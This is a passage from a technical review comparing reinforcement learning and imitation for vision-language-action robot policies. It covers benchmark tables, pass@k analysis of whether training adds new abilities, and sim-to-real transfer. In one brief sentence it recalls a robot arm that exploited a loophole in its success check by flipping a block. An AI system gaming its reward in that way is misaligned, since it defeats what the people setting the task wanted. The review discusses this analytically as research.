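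- In the Goal suite, cloning brought success on all three held-out tasks down to 0% almost immediately. Reinforcement learning raised it by 5 to 15 points.
- In the Object suite, cloning failed on two tasks and improved the third, putting milk in a basket, from 57.8% to 74.6%. Reinforcement learning improved all three, by as much as 36.5 points for the salad dressing.
- In the Spatial suite, cloning lost 10 points on one task and failed completely on the others. Reinforcement learning improved the first from 43.3% to 71.8% and the others by 7.1 and 13.3 points.

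Both methods started from the model trained on one demonstration per task, and those demonstrations appear to have included the held-out tasks. This would explain why the model already succeeded in 43.3% of attempts at one held-out task and 57.8% at another. The "unseen" tasks were therefore unseen only in the second stage of training, and they do not count as new tasks in the sense used in this report.

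The experiment measures how training on nine tasks affects a weak skill at a tenth. Cloning mostly destroyed the skill, which is unsurprising because nothing in the 450 demonstrations would preserve it. Including the tenth task's single demonstration in the second stage might have prevented much of the damage, but the experiment did not test this. The gains from reinforcement learning are more interesting, because avoiding damage cannot by itself produce a gain of 36.5 points. Practice at fetching other groceries evidently improved the robot's handling of the salad dressing. For the milk, though, cloning helped just as much as reinforcement learning, with gains of 16.8 and 16.4 points respectively. In the version published at ICLR in 2026, Li and colleagues describe the overall result as "robust generalization", which is generous given how small some of the gains are.

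### A model that practice did not make more robust

RIPT-VLA is a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Tan and colleagues trained further with reinforcement learning in 2025. Fei and colleagues included it in LIBERO-Plus, so we can compare it with its imitation-trained counterpart under the same changes. Ye and colleagues list the scores below.

| Success on LIBERO-Plus (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|
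| Camera | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Starting pose | 31.9 | 31.2 |
| Wording | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| Background | 93.3 | 91.6 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| Layout | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Overall | 69.6 | 68.4 |

RIPT-VLA is not ahead in any category. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports slightly different totals, 71.4% and 70.4%, with the same gap of about one point. These results are hard to reconcile with the first study, in which reinforcement learning more than doubled success from new starting poses even though the arm's starting pose never varied in training.

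The most likely explanation is that the policies had different amounts left to learn. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of standard LIBERO attempts before reinforcement learning and 97.5% afterwards. A policy that almost never fails during training seldom reaches an awkward position, so it gets little training signal to change its movements. OpenVLA was still poor at the plate task when reinforcement learning began, and the objects could be anywhere in a fairly large area. It must have missed, dropped and nudged objects thousands of times, in positions that no planner would have chosen. VLA-RFT, which trained in a learned world model, mostly improved without becoming less sensitive to disturbance, which also suggests that reinforcement learning does not automatically make a policy robust.

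One could test this explanation by varying the starting poses in RIPT-VLA's reinforcement learning. Until then, the explanation rests on a comparison between two experiments that also differ in many other ways, including the algorithm and the number of cameras.

The choice of base model affected LIBERO-Plus scores far more than reinforcement learning did. With changed starting poses, the imitation-trained StarVLA-α scored about twice as high as either version of OpenVLA-OFT.

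### Wider data or a different objective

Switching from imitation to reinforcement learning changes two things at once. The policy trains in situations that it reaches by itself, and it trains on success instead of resemblance. In principle one can change either without the other:

| | Situations from demonstrations | Situations the policy reaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained to copy actions** | Ordinary behaviour cloning | DAgger |
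| **Trained on rewards** | Offline reinforcement learning | PPO, GRPO |

The plate experiment compares the top left with the bottom right, so it can't separate the two causes. It does make it unlikely that reinforcement learning did better just because it used more data. The 64,000 planner demonstrations contain about 1.26 million steps. PPO took around 2 million steps in the rerun, but it overtook the imitation model on unseen objects and tables after 400,000. The demonstrations also came from randomly arranged scenes. If the data explain the difference, it must be because of which situations they contain.

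The objectives themselves are closer than they look. For a reward $R$ of 1 or 0 per attempt, the basic formula for improving the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,l)\Big]$$

Failed attempts have $R=0$ and drop out of the sum, leaving the same update that cloning with cross-entropy would make if the policy's own successes were the demonstrations. PPO and GRPO also explicitly lower the probability of actions that went worse than expected. Otherwise, a single update differs from cloning mainly in where the recordings come from. Over a whole training run, reinforcement learning also keeps replacing the recordings with new ones from the improved policy.

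It therefore makes sense to ask how far cloning gets with recordings that reinforcement learning produced. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, developed a method called PLD that does this in three stages:

1. The VLA stays frozen, and for each task a small network learns by reinforcement learning to correct its actions. On LIBERO, these corrected policies succeed in over 95% of attempts.
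2. The VLA starts an attempt alone and acts for a random number of steps. Then the small network begins correcting it and finishes the task. The successful attempts become new demonstrations.
3. The VLA trains on the new demonstrations by ordinary cloning.

The second stage resembles DAgger, with the corrected policy as the expert. The VLA gets itself into difficult situations, and the recordings show how to recover from them.

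Xiao and colleagues then trained π0 by cloning on equal amounts of data from three sources: PLD, human demonstrators, and π0's own successful attempts. Each time, the data covered only some of the 90 tasks in LIBERO's largest suite, and the tests covered all 90.

| Success (%) by share of tasks in the data | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks, PLD data | 94.1 | 96.8 | 87.2 | 86.4 |
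| Trained tasks, human data | 79.6 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| Trained tasks, own successes | 52.3 | 19.8 | 50.6 | 42.3 |
| Other tasks, PLD data | 24.4 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 26.8 |
| Other tasks, human data | 21.4 | 24.0 | 28.6 | 25.6 |
| Other tasks, own successes | 5.6 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On trained tasks, PLD data beat human data by 4 to 15 points with the same cloning objective, so a policy can get some of the benefit of reinforcement learning without training on a reward itself. On other tasks, the two sources were nearly equal, so PLD data made the policy more reliable on the tasks it covered, but this advantage did not extend to tasks outside the data. Human data on the short tasks prepared the policy better for a set of long tasks with one human demonstration each.

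The poor results from training on π0's own successes show that recordings of the policy's own attempts are not enough. Training on them applies the formula above only once. A weak policy also succeeds mostly where the task is easy, so its successes provide little information about the situations where it needs help.

An experiment on a real robot arm shows the effect of the data's breadth separately from its quality. Xiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two policies to pick up a cube, one that corrected π0 and one that learned without π0's guidance. Both reached 100% success. Each policy then produced 200 demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned π0 on each set separately by cloning. π0 picked up the cube in 30 of 30 trials after training on the first policy's demonstrations, 16 after training on the second's, and 10 after training on human demonstrations. The failures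 typically began when the robot pushed the cube into a corner of the work area, where the gripper got stuck. Only the first policy's demonstrations included cubes in that corner.

The difference must come from what the recordings covered, since the objective and the number of demonstrations were the same and both sets came from policies that always succeeded. On ten simulated tasks, including more of the VLA's own behaviour improved results until the VLA was acting alone for up to 60% of an attempt, and made them worse beyond that.

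Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, trained small policies on the same 90 LIBERO tasks and found that standard reinforcement learning tends to produce policies that do each task in only one way. Their method, DLR, sorts human demonstrations into three patterns of movement, trains a policy to imitate whichever pattern is specified, and then improves each pattern with PPO. One resulting policy can turn a book either clockwise or anticlockwise to fit it into a holder.

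Yang and colleagues then used recordings from these policies to pretrain larger models by cloning, and briefly fine-tuned the models on human demonstrations from the four standard suites. Average success for OpenVLA was 5.9% without the pretraining, 9.4% with recordings from standard reinforcement learning, and 16.7% with an equal amount of DLR data. For π0 the figures were 0.2%, 13.5% and 16.5%. The more varied DLR data thus gave better results with the same cloning objective. But these success rates are all very low. The researchers also did not test pretraining on human demonstrations of the 90 tasks, so it is unclear whether either kind of generated data is better than human demonstrations.

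Reinforcement learning exposes a policy to many situations on the way to a single efficient solution. In the plate experiment, Liu and colleagues found that the practised policy had covered more of the workspace and a wider range of gripper angles than the imitation policy, but this coverage includes all attempts during training, even failures. The earlier finding that reinforcement learning narrows a robot's behaviour is about finished policies, so the two results are consistent. Recordings of the finished policy alone lack most of the breadth seen in training, which is why PLD lets the unfinished VLA begin each attempt.

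On balance, the evidence suggests that the data is the main reason for better recovery from unfamiliar states. PLD still needs the reward, because without it there would be no corrected policy to demonstrate the way out of the corner. The plate task lacks a DAgger control, in which the planner would have labelled the situations that the imitation policy reached. This would have taken little extra work, since the planner was already running in the simulator. If imitation had then reached 80% from new starting poses, the data would have explained the whole improvement, with no contribution from the objective.

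### Unequal costs

None of these comparisons uses the same budget for both methods, and it is not obvious what an equal budget would be. Planner demonstrations take almost no human time once the simulator and planner exist, whereas people would need about 270 hours to make 16,000 demonstrations at one minute each. PPO on the plate task needed 140 demonstrations and 42 hours on one data-centre processor. It also needed a simulated scene and a success check, which somebody has to build for each new task. PLD uses up to 250,000 extra simulated steps per task, and its human-data baseline received no extra demonstrations to compensate.

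Scherer, Watson and colleagues, in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behaviour Models with Learned Rewards*, call it an open question whether reinforcement learning is more data-efficient than collecting more human demonstrations. Their method reuses the demonstrations to learn a reward that gives feedback throughout an attempt instead of only at the end. It improved π0.5 on all six of their manipulation tasks and raised the success rate to at least 90% on five of them.

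A newer base model and broader demonstrations can sometimes help more than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised OpenVLA-OFT's average on 12 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks by 30 points, to 68.8%. With imitation alone, StarVLA-α averaged about 95% on the same tasks in the benchmark's randomised scenes, based on results from Ye and colleagues. StarVLA-α has a more recent vision-language model and trained on demonstrations from both tidy and randomised scenes of all 50 tasks, while the OpenVLA-OFT version had a single camera. Because of these differences, the gap is weak evidence about which training method works better.

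## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or strengthens old ones

Suppose a robot puts a bowl on a plate in 5% of its attempts before reinforcement learning and in 95% afterwards. The training has made it far more useful, but it could already do the task. The base policy would have had a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 tries. Reinforcement learning would have added a new ability if the base policy never got the bowl onto the plate, however often it tried, and the trained policy did.

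### Pass@k and the capability boundary

A success rate can't separate these cases, especially when it averages over many tasks. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, separate them with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. They define a policy's capability boundary as the set of tasks it can solve at least once under unlimited sampling:

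$$\mathcal B(\pi)=\Big\{q:\ \lim_{k\to\infty}\text{pass@}k(q,\pi)>0\Big\}$$

Here $q$ is a task and $\pi$ a policy. In their terms, reinforcement learning expands capability if the trained policy's set contains a task missing from the base policy's set. It improves efficiency if both policies can solve a task but the trained one succeeds more often on a single try.

In practice, researchers run a task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes and estimate

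$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the recorded ones include a success. A count of zero leaves a lot open. A policy that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. After 64 failures the limit is 4.6%, and after 1,024 it is 0.3%.

The definition is not much use for robots if taken literally, because a VLA with token outputs has some tiny chance of making any movement its bins can express. As with sampling support, a claim that reinforcement learning expanded a policy's abilities is meaningful only if it states how many attempts the base policy had.

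Reinforcement learning with a sparse reward also can't directly teach a policy tasks that it almost never completes, which is why the RoboTwin policies without demonstrations stayed at 0%. Something else has to make success more likely first, such as practice on easier scenes or related tasks, or a reward for partial progress.

### The dispute about language models

Yue and colleagues (2025), the best-known sceptics, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Zhai and colleagues' summary, the pass@k curves of the base and trained models converge at large $k$. On this view, training only shifts probability towards solutions the base model could already produce.

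Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, suspect that this is because the web is full of mathematics, so a base model has already learned from many correct solutions. They chose a task with less coverage on the web, in which a vision-language model sees a picture of a maze and writes out the moves from start to goal. Training covered routes of at most five moves and two turns. On mazes that needed five or more moves, the base model stayed at or near 0% even with 512 attempts. The trained model solved some mazes with six or seven moves, longer than any it had practised. Both models failed on mazes with eight or more moves.

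It is less clear that the base model lacked the ability. Choosing five directions at random would produce the right five-move route once in 1,024 attempts on average, which gives a 39% chance of at least one success in 512 attempts. A model that does worse than this is probably repeating the same kinds of wrong answer, and training may mainly have needed to stop this repetition. The reward was also dense, giving credit for every correct move up to the first mistake. It therefore compared each attempt with the right answer step by step and supplied much of the information that a demonstration would.

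Zhai and colleagues tested a language model that can search a small set of documents. Some questions required a chain of searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model first had to identify the director. The researchers trained one copy by imitation and another by reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions, then gave each model 64 attempts at every test question.

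| Questions solved at least once, out of 100 | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained over base by reinforcement learning | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning enlarged the capability boundary on the chained questions, where the trained model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts instead of shrinking. But the counts are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. Across both kinds of search question there were ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. On mathematics, which was not in the training, there were three gains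 and three losses.

They also trace the improvement to a shift among strategies the base model already had, mostly towards those that make better use of search results. Their account of the mechanism is therefore close to that of the sceptics. The disagreement is partly about whether a success too rare to appear in 64 attempts counts as an old ability or a new one.

Like the search agent, robots have to respond to the results of their own actions, so a success may depend on a chain of steps, each unlikely until the one before it works. Robots may also resemble the maze solver, because robot recordings are much scarcer than text and the base policy may lack the right movement. That leaves more room for reinforcement learning to add new abilities, but it also means fewer first successes for a sparse reward to reinforce.

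### Pass@k for robot policies

*Look Before You Leap* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for two imitation-trained models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on tasks from three simulated benchmarks. With 50 attempts per task, average success was 33% for a single attempt and 92% for the best of 32. Success at turning a switch rose from 31% to nearly 100%. Success at stacking cubes rose from 2% to 50%, which is about what 32 independent attempts with a 2% chance each would give.

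They describe cube stacking as beyond the base policy's ability, but by the pass@k definition it is within that ability, since the policy sometimes succeeds. On tasks like these, reinforcement learning could raise success from 33% to 92% without adding a new ability.

Producing a good action is easier than recognising one before trying it. Xie and colleagues used a tree search in simulation to train a small model that scores the frozen VLA's proposed actions. On 12 RoboTwin tasks, choosing the best-scoring proposal raised π0.5's success rate from 62.7% to 67.8%. This gain is a small part of the difference in success rate between one attempt and 32, perhaps because a robot that picks among proposals still can't start again after a bad choice.

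These measurements don't include a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, compared π0 before and after such training, using 32 combinations of task and starting state in ManiSkill and up to 256 attempts at each. The trained policy was far ahead at small $k$, but its lead narrowed as the number of attempts grew. It needed 123 attempts on average to collect 64 successes, while the base policy needed 258. The researchers conclude that the base policy was often already capable of the successful behaviour and that training made it easier to obtain, much as Yue and colleagues argued for mathematics.

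They also tested whether the trained policy had kept the base policy's variety. For each of the base policy's successes, they found the most similar success in a sample of each policy's attempts, then averaged the similarities. The trained policy scored 73% with four attempts, about as much as the base policy with eight. From 32 attempts on, the base policy scored higher. When both samples contained 64 successes, the base policy scored 95% and the trained policy 91%, so reinforcement learning seems to have removed little of the base policy's variety.

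However, this measure cannot detect a new method, because the reference set contains only the base policy's successes and a movement that only the trained policy makes does not count. It would be more informative to check how well 256 base attempts cover the trained policy's successes. A separate count found 3.36 distinct kinds of success for the trained policy and 3.13 for the base policy, a difference that chance could explain. Both measures compare the network's internal representations of the camera images, so they reflect the robot's movements only indirectly.

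If ordinary training does little to widen the range of successful methods, training can reward variety directly. Li, Liu and colleagues added a bonus for successful attempts that differ from others at the same scene. Failed attempts get no bonus, because the robot could otherwise increase its reward by finding new ways to fail. Average success across conditions outside the training set was 53.4% for π0, compared with 48.1% under ordinary reinforcement learning, and 73.1% for π0.5, compared with 71.1%.

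Some results look more like the addition of new abilities. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) reports on a vision-language model with nine billion parameters that controls a robot. On 9 of 50 RoboTwin tasks, the model never succeeded after supervised fine-tuning but succeeded at least once after reinforcement learning. The same happened in 4 of 80 LIBERO-PRO tests, each with ten starting states, and in one of these the number of successes rose from zero to eight.

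A rise from zero to eight out of ten is a real improvement, although the true success rate before training could have been well above zero. A rise from zero to one means very little. If a policy's success rate is 5% and training does not change it, ten new attempts still have a 40% chance of including a success. The nine RoboTwin tasks would be much better evidence if the fine-tuned model had first failed several hundred times at each.

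### The policy that pushed the can

The most widely discussed example of a new robot behaviour comes from SimpleVLA-RL, in which Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on RoboTwin 2.0. In every demonstration of moving a can next to a pot, the robot grasps the can, carries it and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy sometimes pushed the can into place instead. It also learned to push objects when the task was to place one to the left or right of another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut", and compare it to the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that developed new ways of reasoning during reinforcement learning.

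Pushing was clearly new compared with the fine-tuning demonstrations, but OpenVLA's pretraining very probably included pushing by a single arm of a different type. The pretraining recordings come from Open X-Embodiment, which includes Language Table, a large collection of recordings of a robot arm pushing blocks around a table. The policy may therefore have adapted an old skill to a new robot and a new goal.

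The base policy may also have pushed cans by accident. It failed in 72% of its tests on this task, and a gripper that closes too early or too far to one side can easily push the can. A few of these pushes would have ended near the pot and earned a reward. Li and colleagues show examples of pushing but do not report how often the policy pushed before or after training, so their examples don't show that pushing began during reinforcement learning.

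One could run the base policy several thousand times with the same randomness as in training and count the successes without a grasp. These would not be hard to count, because the simulator tracks whether the gripper is holding something. If there were a few dozen, training made a rare behaviour common. If there were none, the behaviour probably developed in stages during training, for example starting with cans that needed only a short push.

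It is also unclear why the policy came to favor pushing over grasping. Li and colleagues call pushing more efficient, but their reward is 1 for any success, fast or slow. Pushing may have succeeded more often because it avoids the risk of a bad grasp. Their version of GRPO also slightly favors shorter attempts, because it divides each attempt's contribution by the number of actions in it. Every action in a successful 75-step push therefore gets twice the boost of an action in an equally rewarded 150-step grasp.

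Someone who wants a can next to a pot will usually be content if the robot pushes it there. Unless the robot knocks the can over or moves the pot instead, pushing carries out the instruction and is a new method for a known task, relative to the fine-tuning data. The arm in the Lego example exploited a loophole when it flipped a block over to raise its underside, which nobody who wanted a stack would have accepted.

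The success check still matters, because it determines which requirements the policy has to meet. Pushing a can may work well on a bare table, but a person might demonstrate grasping because pushing would spill an open can or bunch up a tablecloth. If the simulation and the check leave these problems out, the policy isn't penalised for pushing. Pushing also depends on friction between the can and the table, which a simulator may get wrong.

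### What small changes in the weights can mean

Other researchers study the network instead of the robot's behavior. If reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model, the abilities may seem to have been there already.

Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, trained π0.5 on five LIBERO tasks while freezing all but one of its layers. The part that generates actions has 18 layers, and training just one of them, especially a later one, worked about as well as training them all. On one task, final success was between 88% and 95% whichever of these layers they trained. Results varied more among the layers that process images and language, from 49% to 93% on the same task. On three real-robot tasks, the single-layer version succeeded in all 30 trials of each task, as did the fully trained version.

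A small network shifted their VLA's proposed actions towards higher estimated rewards, a critic chose which ones to carry out, and the VLA then learned to reproduce the actions taken. To check whether the VLA itself had improved, they ran it without the small network or the critic. It did better than before on all five tasks, and on some it nearly matched the complete system.

The base policy already succeeded at each of the five tasks 40 to 60% of the time, so the tasks were well within its abilities. The experiment therefore shows that one layer is enough to make a policy more reliable. It would be more relevant to whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities if the base policy's success rates had started near zero.

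Oh and colleagues, who found that most of π0.5's gain came from changes to its timestep modules, also measured the rank of the changes. Rank here is the number of independent directions needed to account for 95% of the change in a weight matrix. In the timestep modules, the rank was 6 to 30 after reinforcement learning and 250 to 650 after ordinary imitation. In a follow-up test, keeping only the four most important directions preserved most of the improvement.

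The low rank of reinforcement learning's changes to the timestep modules comes mainly from the choice of training points. It is therefore weak evidence about whether a policy learned something new or only adjusted what imitation had taught it. Ordinary imitation trains these modules at every point in the refinement from noise to action, while reinforcement learning trains them only at the few points that the robot uses when it acts. When Oh and colleagues restricted imitation to the same few points, its changes also had low rank.

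The size of a change in the weights is a poor measure of how new the resulting behaviour is. Suppose a policy with token outputs gives a pushing action a probability of 1% in some situation. Adding 5 to the network's score for that action raises the probability to 60%. This changes a single number, yet the robot may now push most of the time, and each push leads to situations the old policy rarely reached. A large change in the weights can also leave the robot's behaviour much as it was, because its effects can cancel out.

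A single layer isn't very small either. If the roughly 300 million weights in the action-generating part are spread evenly over its layers, each has about 17 million. Jia and colleagues also found that changing one layer altered how later, frozen layers distributed their attention between images, words and actions. So neither finding rules out a new ability, but showing one requires comparing what the robots do.

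### A reasoning model that learned without demonstrations

Learning a task that nobody demonstrated is a harder test than finding a new way to do a familiar one. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a general reasoning model that learned to control robots by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They did not train it on any robot demonstrations in this project.

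One round of control works like this:

1. The model receives the camera images and the current position of each gripper. Everything from earlier rounds stays in its context.
2. It reasons in writing, on average for about 3,200 tokens.
3. It outputs how far each gripper should move and turn, in centimetres and radians.
4. Conventional software computes the joint angles for the new position and moves the arm there.

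The reward and the comparison of attempts within groups are similar to those in SimpleVLA-RL. The untrained model succeeded in only about 2% of attempts on LIBERO's three easier suites and 0.4% on the Long suite, so practice began with the easier suites.

After 225 training steps, the model's success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, still far below the 96.9% of π0.5, which had trained on demonstrations of every LIBERO task. But the model outscores π0.5 when the tests change what the robot has to do. The scores for π0.5 come from earlier publications.

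| Success (%) | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7 | 62.2 |
| LIBERO-PRO, average of four kinds of change | 53.3 | 62.1 |
| LIBERO-PRO, different task in a familiar scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects in swapped positions | 20.8 | 57.5 |

LIBERO-Plus mostly changes how the scene looks, and both models lose about 12 points on it. π0.5 also stays ahead when LIBERO-PRO rewords the instruction or restyles the objects, two changes the table doesn't list separately. π0.5 fails when the demonstrated movement no longer fits the instruction, whereas the reasoning model loses only about 17 points.

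The changed tasks are new in the sense that the reasoning model never practised them and no robot demonstration in its training reached their goals. But they resemble tasks it did practise, since most involve a familiar kind of movement with a different object or destination. The Long suite is a similar case. Practice on the other three suites raised the model's success rate on the Long tasks from 0.4% to 39.0% before it had practised any of them. It then succeeded often enough for training to continue directly on those tasks, and the final rate was 53.2%.

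Even this improvement may not count as an expansion of the capability boundary under the pass@k definition. If the original 0.4% chance applied equally to every attempt, 256 attempts would have had a 64% chance of including a success. But a robot that succeeds once in 250 attempts is useless in practice, while one that succeeds half the time is at least a starting point. The capability boundary is therefore a way to find out where an ability came from, but a poor measure of how useful the training was.

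The skills also carried over to other simulators and robots. On RoboLab-120, 120 tasks the model had not practised, the success rate rose from 5.4% to 22.1% after training on LIBERO alone. After further practice on two tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, the rate reached 37.3%, compared with 28.0% for a different version of π0.5.

Tang and colleagues then tested the models on a real two-armed robot of a type not used in training. The tasks were to pick up various objects and line up three blocks with a set square. The untrained model failed all 30 trials, the model that had practised only on LIBERO succeeded in 7, and the final model succeeded in 18. The final model had practised both tasks in simulation, so its trials tested whether it could handle a new robot and real surroundings, not new tasks.

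The model also did tasks unlike any it had practiced. It drew a simple line version of *The Starry Night* on a whiteboard. When asked to test whether a solution was alkaline, it chose phenolphthalein over iodine and ethanol, and the solution turned pink. These are single examples without a success rate, and the model needed a detailed description of the robot and the task.

### A trained planner above a frozen VLA

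A reasoning model can also leave the movements to a VLA. In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter planner that looks at the scene, tells a frozen VLA what to do next and checks the result. They first trained it to imitate the successful attempts of a larger planner that could consult notes on earlier attempts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using task success as the only reward.

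| Success (%) | Original planner | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, swapped positions and changed tasks | 18.1 | 65.1 | 71.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 19.2 | 66.7 | 72.2 |

Imitation accounts for about nine-tenths of the gain in both tests. Neither kind of training changed the VLA, so the robot could learn to use its existing movements better but could not learn a new way to grip or push.

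The untrained planner is also a misleading baseline, because it lowered the VLA's score. On the LIBERO-PRO tests, the same frozen VLA reached 50.0% without any planner. Much of the rise to 65.1% may therefore come from learning to give the VLA commands it can carry out. The fully trained planner adds 21 points over the VLA alone. On LIBERO-Plus, the system reached 72.2%, while π0.5 reached 84.4% in one evaluation and 85.7% in another with imitation alone, so the planner is not a general improvement on a good VLA.

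LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 test scenes, with one attempt at each. After reinforcement learning, the planner succeeded in 1,547 scenes where the imitation-trained version had failed, and failed in 999 where that version had succeeded. Success in a given scene is partly chance, so even an unchanged planner would get different results in many scenes on a second run. The net gain of 548 scenes is therefore a better measure than the 1,547, which should not be counted as new abilities.

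Reinforcement learning did more in a second system, where the planner writes programs to control the arm instead of calling a VLA. Imitation raised the planner's success rate from 2.7% to 18.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 28.5%. The larger planner that taught it reached only 20.3%, so reinforcement learning can take a planner past its teacher. Nearly all of the improvement was on the Object tasks, which made up most of the teacher's successful examples. The teacher scored 0% on the Spatial tasks with changed goals, and so did the planner after both stages.

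### How much comes from reasoning and how much from practice

Unlike π0.5, the reasoning model of Tang and colleagues produces long written reasoning and was trained with reinforcement learning. Either difference could have contributed to its results on changed tasks.

The model needed both reasoning and practice to do well. Before training, it could already reason at length but succeeded in only 1.6% of LIBERO attempts. After training, its success rate fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when it was set to reason briefly, using about 860 tokens per round instead of 3,200. This drop probably overstates how much the task requires long reasoning, because the model had practised only at the longer setting. A model that had practised with short reasoning might have learned to manage with it.

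It is plausible that pretraining supplied the ability to understand instructions and recognise objects, while practice taught the model to turn what it saw into movements of the right size and direction. That would explain why practice on one set of tasks helped with others, including some on another robot, and why a new instruction lowers performance so little. Reinforcement learning barely changed the model's general abilities, with scores on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision falling by an average of 0.15 points, so the model could still interpret an instruction it had never practised.

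Stronger general models need less training of this kind. Under the same conditions, GPT-6 Astra reached 80.6% on LIBERO and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 76.2% at their highest reasoning settings, without Tang and colleagues' training. At medium settings, both scored just under 50%. Astra's pretraining included recordings of remotely controlled robots, so its result doesn't show that reasoning about images and text is enough.

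Exploration explains less of the rise from 1.6% to 74.4% than it may appear to. On the easier suites, the model first succeeded by reasoning, in about one of every 50 attempts, and practice then made such successes common. On most tasks in the two-armed simulator, it almost never succeeded at first, so the researchers waited until practice on LIBERO had raised its success rates on the two-armed tasks. They then trained it on the two that gave the strongest signal.

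The comparison with π0.5 doesn't show whether the reward or the model caused the difference in scores on changed tasks. The two models differ in training, but also in size, how they control the arm and how much of an attempt they keep in memory. It would help to train the same 27-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts, including written reasoning, and test it on LIBERO-PRO. If it also followed new instructions in more than half of its attempts, the reasoning would explain most of the difference. It would also help to give π0.5 the same practice with rewards on LIBERO. If its score on changed tasks stayed near 1%, practice without reasoning would not be enough.

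## Whether gains made in simulation carry over to real robots

A policy trained in a simulator adapts to the simulator's images and physics, which don't quite match the real world's. Roboticists call these differences the sim-to-real gap, and the two main ones are in appearance and contact physics.

Differences in appearance between simulation and reality cause errors before the robot touches anything. A simulated mug has no scratches or odd reflections, so a network that learned from it may misjudge the position of a real mug by a centimetre, and the gripper closes beside the handle. Differences in contact physics matter from the first touch. A can that leaves the gripper at 30 centimetres per second slides 1.5 centimetres if the coefficient of friction is 0.3, but only 0.9 centimetres if it is 0.5. That 6-millimetre difference hardly matters when the robot is putting a can next to a pot,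 but it would ruin an attempt to slide something into a slot with 2 millimetres to spare.

### Varying the simulator and copying the real scene

Domain randomisation trains the policy in many versions of the simulator at once. If $\phi$ stands for the settings of one version, such as its friction, lighting and camera position, and $P$ for the range from which the program draws them, training maximises

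$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim P}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rollouts of }\pi_\theta\text{ under }\phi}\,[R]\,\Big]$$

where $R$ is the total reward of an attempt. The hope is that the real world will look to the policy like one more draw from $P$. That fails if the range is too narrow to include the real friction. A very wide range has a cost too, because a policy that can't tell how slippery the table is may have to push slowly everywhere.

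The alternative is to make the simulator resemble one particular real scene. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. They measured the real camera's position relative to the arm and gave the simulated camera the same view. They also sent the real arm oscillating commands, recorded how its joints moved, and adjusted the simulated motors until they responded the same way. Then they varied friction, textures, lighting and camera position, and replaced the simulated backgrounds with about 27,000 photographs.

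Some projects go further and rebuild the whole scene in simulation, as RialTo (2024) does by scanning the workspace in three dimensions. Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement*, object that this takes too much time and engineering for each new task. They match the measured sizes of the objects in their simulator but don't try to make it look realistic.

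Varying the textures in simulation does little by itself to help a policy work on a real robot. Shi and colleagues trained π0.5 in simulated scenes with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds and tested it directly on a real arm, where it succeeded in 10.9% of pick-and-place attempts.

### A policy trained only in simulation

Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task, then trained it further in 1,000 simulated scenes with their reinforcement learning method, SimpleVLA-RL. The training used no real demonstrations. They tested the model before and after reinforcement learning on a pair of real robot arms, with 50 trials per task and backgrounds it had not trained on.

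| Success on the real robot (%) | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 38 | 70 |
| Place an empty cup | 2 | 10 |
| Pick up a bottle | 0 | 14 |
| Press a bell | 30 | 60 |
| Average | 17.5 | 38.5 |

In the first version of the paper, some of these numbers differ between the text and the table. The text gives 32% for the bowls before practice and 15% for the bottle afterwards, but a later revision matches the table. The text also lists handing over a block as one of the four tasks, but the table has the empty cup instead.

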